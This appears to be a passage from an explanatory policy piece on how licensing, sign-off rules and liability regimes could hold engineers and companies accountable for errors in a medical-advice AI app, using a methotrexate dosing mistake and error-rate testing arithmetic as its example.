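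The six engineers would study privacy, honest communication about risk, and when the app should send someone to a pharmacist or an emergency department. They would also learn which drugs are easy to take wrongly, and how to test for rare mistakes. An app that gives dangerous answers 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of answering 300 test questions about methotrexate without an error. As a rough rule, when a test finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of questions. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need the app to answer about 30,000 questions without an error, and the questions would have to resemble what patients really ask.

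A licensed engineer and the pharmacist would then sign the release. The engineer would vouch for the testing and the technical limits, and the pharmacist for the medical content. Their signatures would apply to one version of the app, so if the larger company replaced the underlying model, both signers would have to test the app and sign again. If either refused, the app couldn't be released, and anyone who replaced that signer would have to see the written reasons for the refusal.

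After the patient's injury, the company would have to correct the app, warn other users and report the error. The board would then investigate the engineer who signed. If she had tested the app thoroughly on weekly medicines and found no errors, she might face no penalty, because even good tests miss some failures. If she had skipped those tests, she could lose her licence. If an engineer had refused to sign and a manager released the app anyway, the company alone would be at fault.

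The table shows what each proposal could add if a government adopted it alone.

| Proposal | How it might prevent the error | What would follow the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | An engineer takes the promise seriously and asks for more tests | Nothing, unless a disciplinary body enforces the oath |
| Compulsory training | Engineers know that they should test medicines with unusual schedules | A penalty if someone had skipped the training |
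| Named approver | One person has to see the test results before release | Investigators know whom to question first |
| Licence | A binding standard requires the tests, and engineers can refuse to work without them | The board can suspend or revoke a licence |
| Personal malpractice liability | Engineers want to avoid a claim | The patient can sue the engineer, though an insurer would usually pay |
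| Strict liability for the company | The company has a financial reason to find the error first | The company pays even if it was careful |

Even under strict liability, the patient would have to show that the advice caused her injury, since she may have misread a correct schedule. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economics paper from June 2026, argues that the best liability rule depends on whether records can show if an injury came from the AI's error, the patient's failure to follow advice, or the natural course of the disease. If they can't, a rule that makes the company pay for every injury also compensates patients who ignored good advice. The app should therefore keep a secure record of each answer and the version that gave it, and the engineer shouldn't sign unless it does.

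The patient could also have asked a general chatbot, and a scheme limited to health products would not require anyone to sign for that answer. To cover such answers, the board would have to require approval for any chatbot that many people use for medical advice, whatever its maker says it is for.
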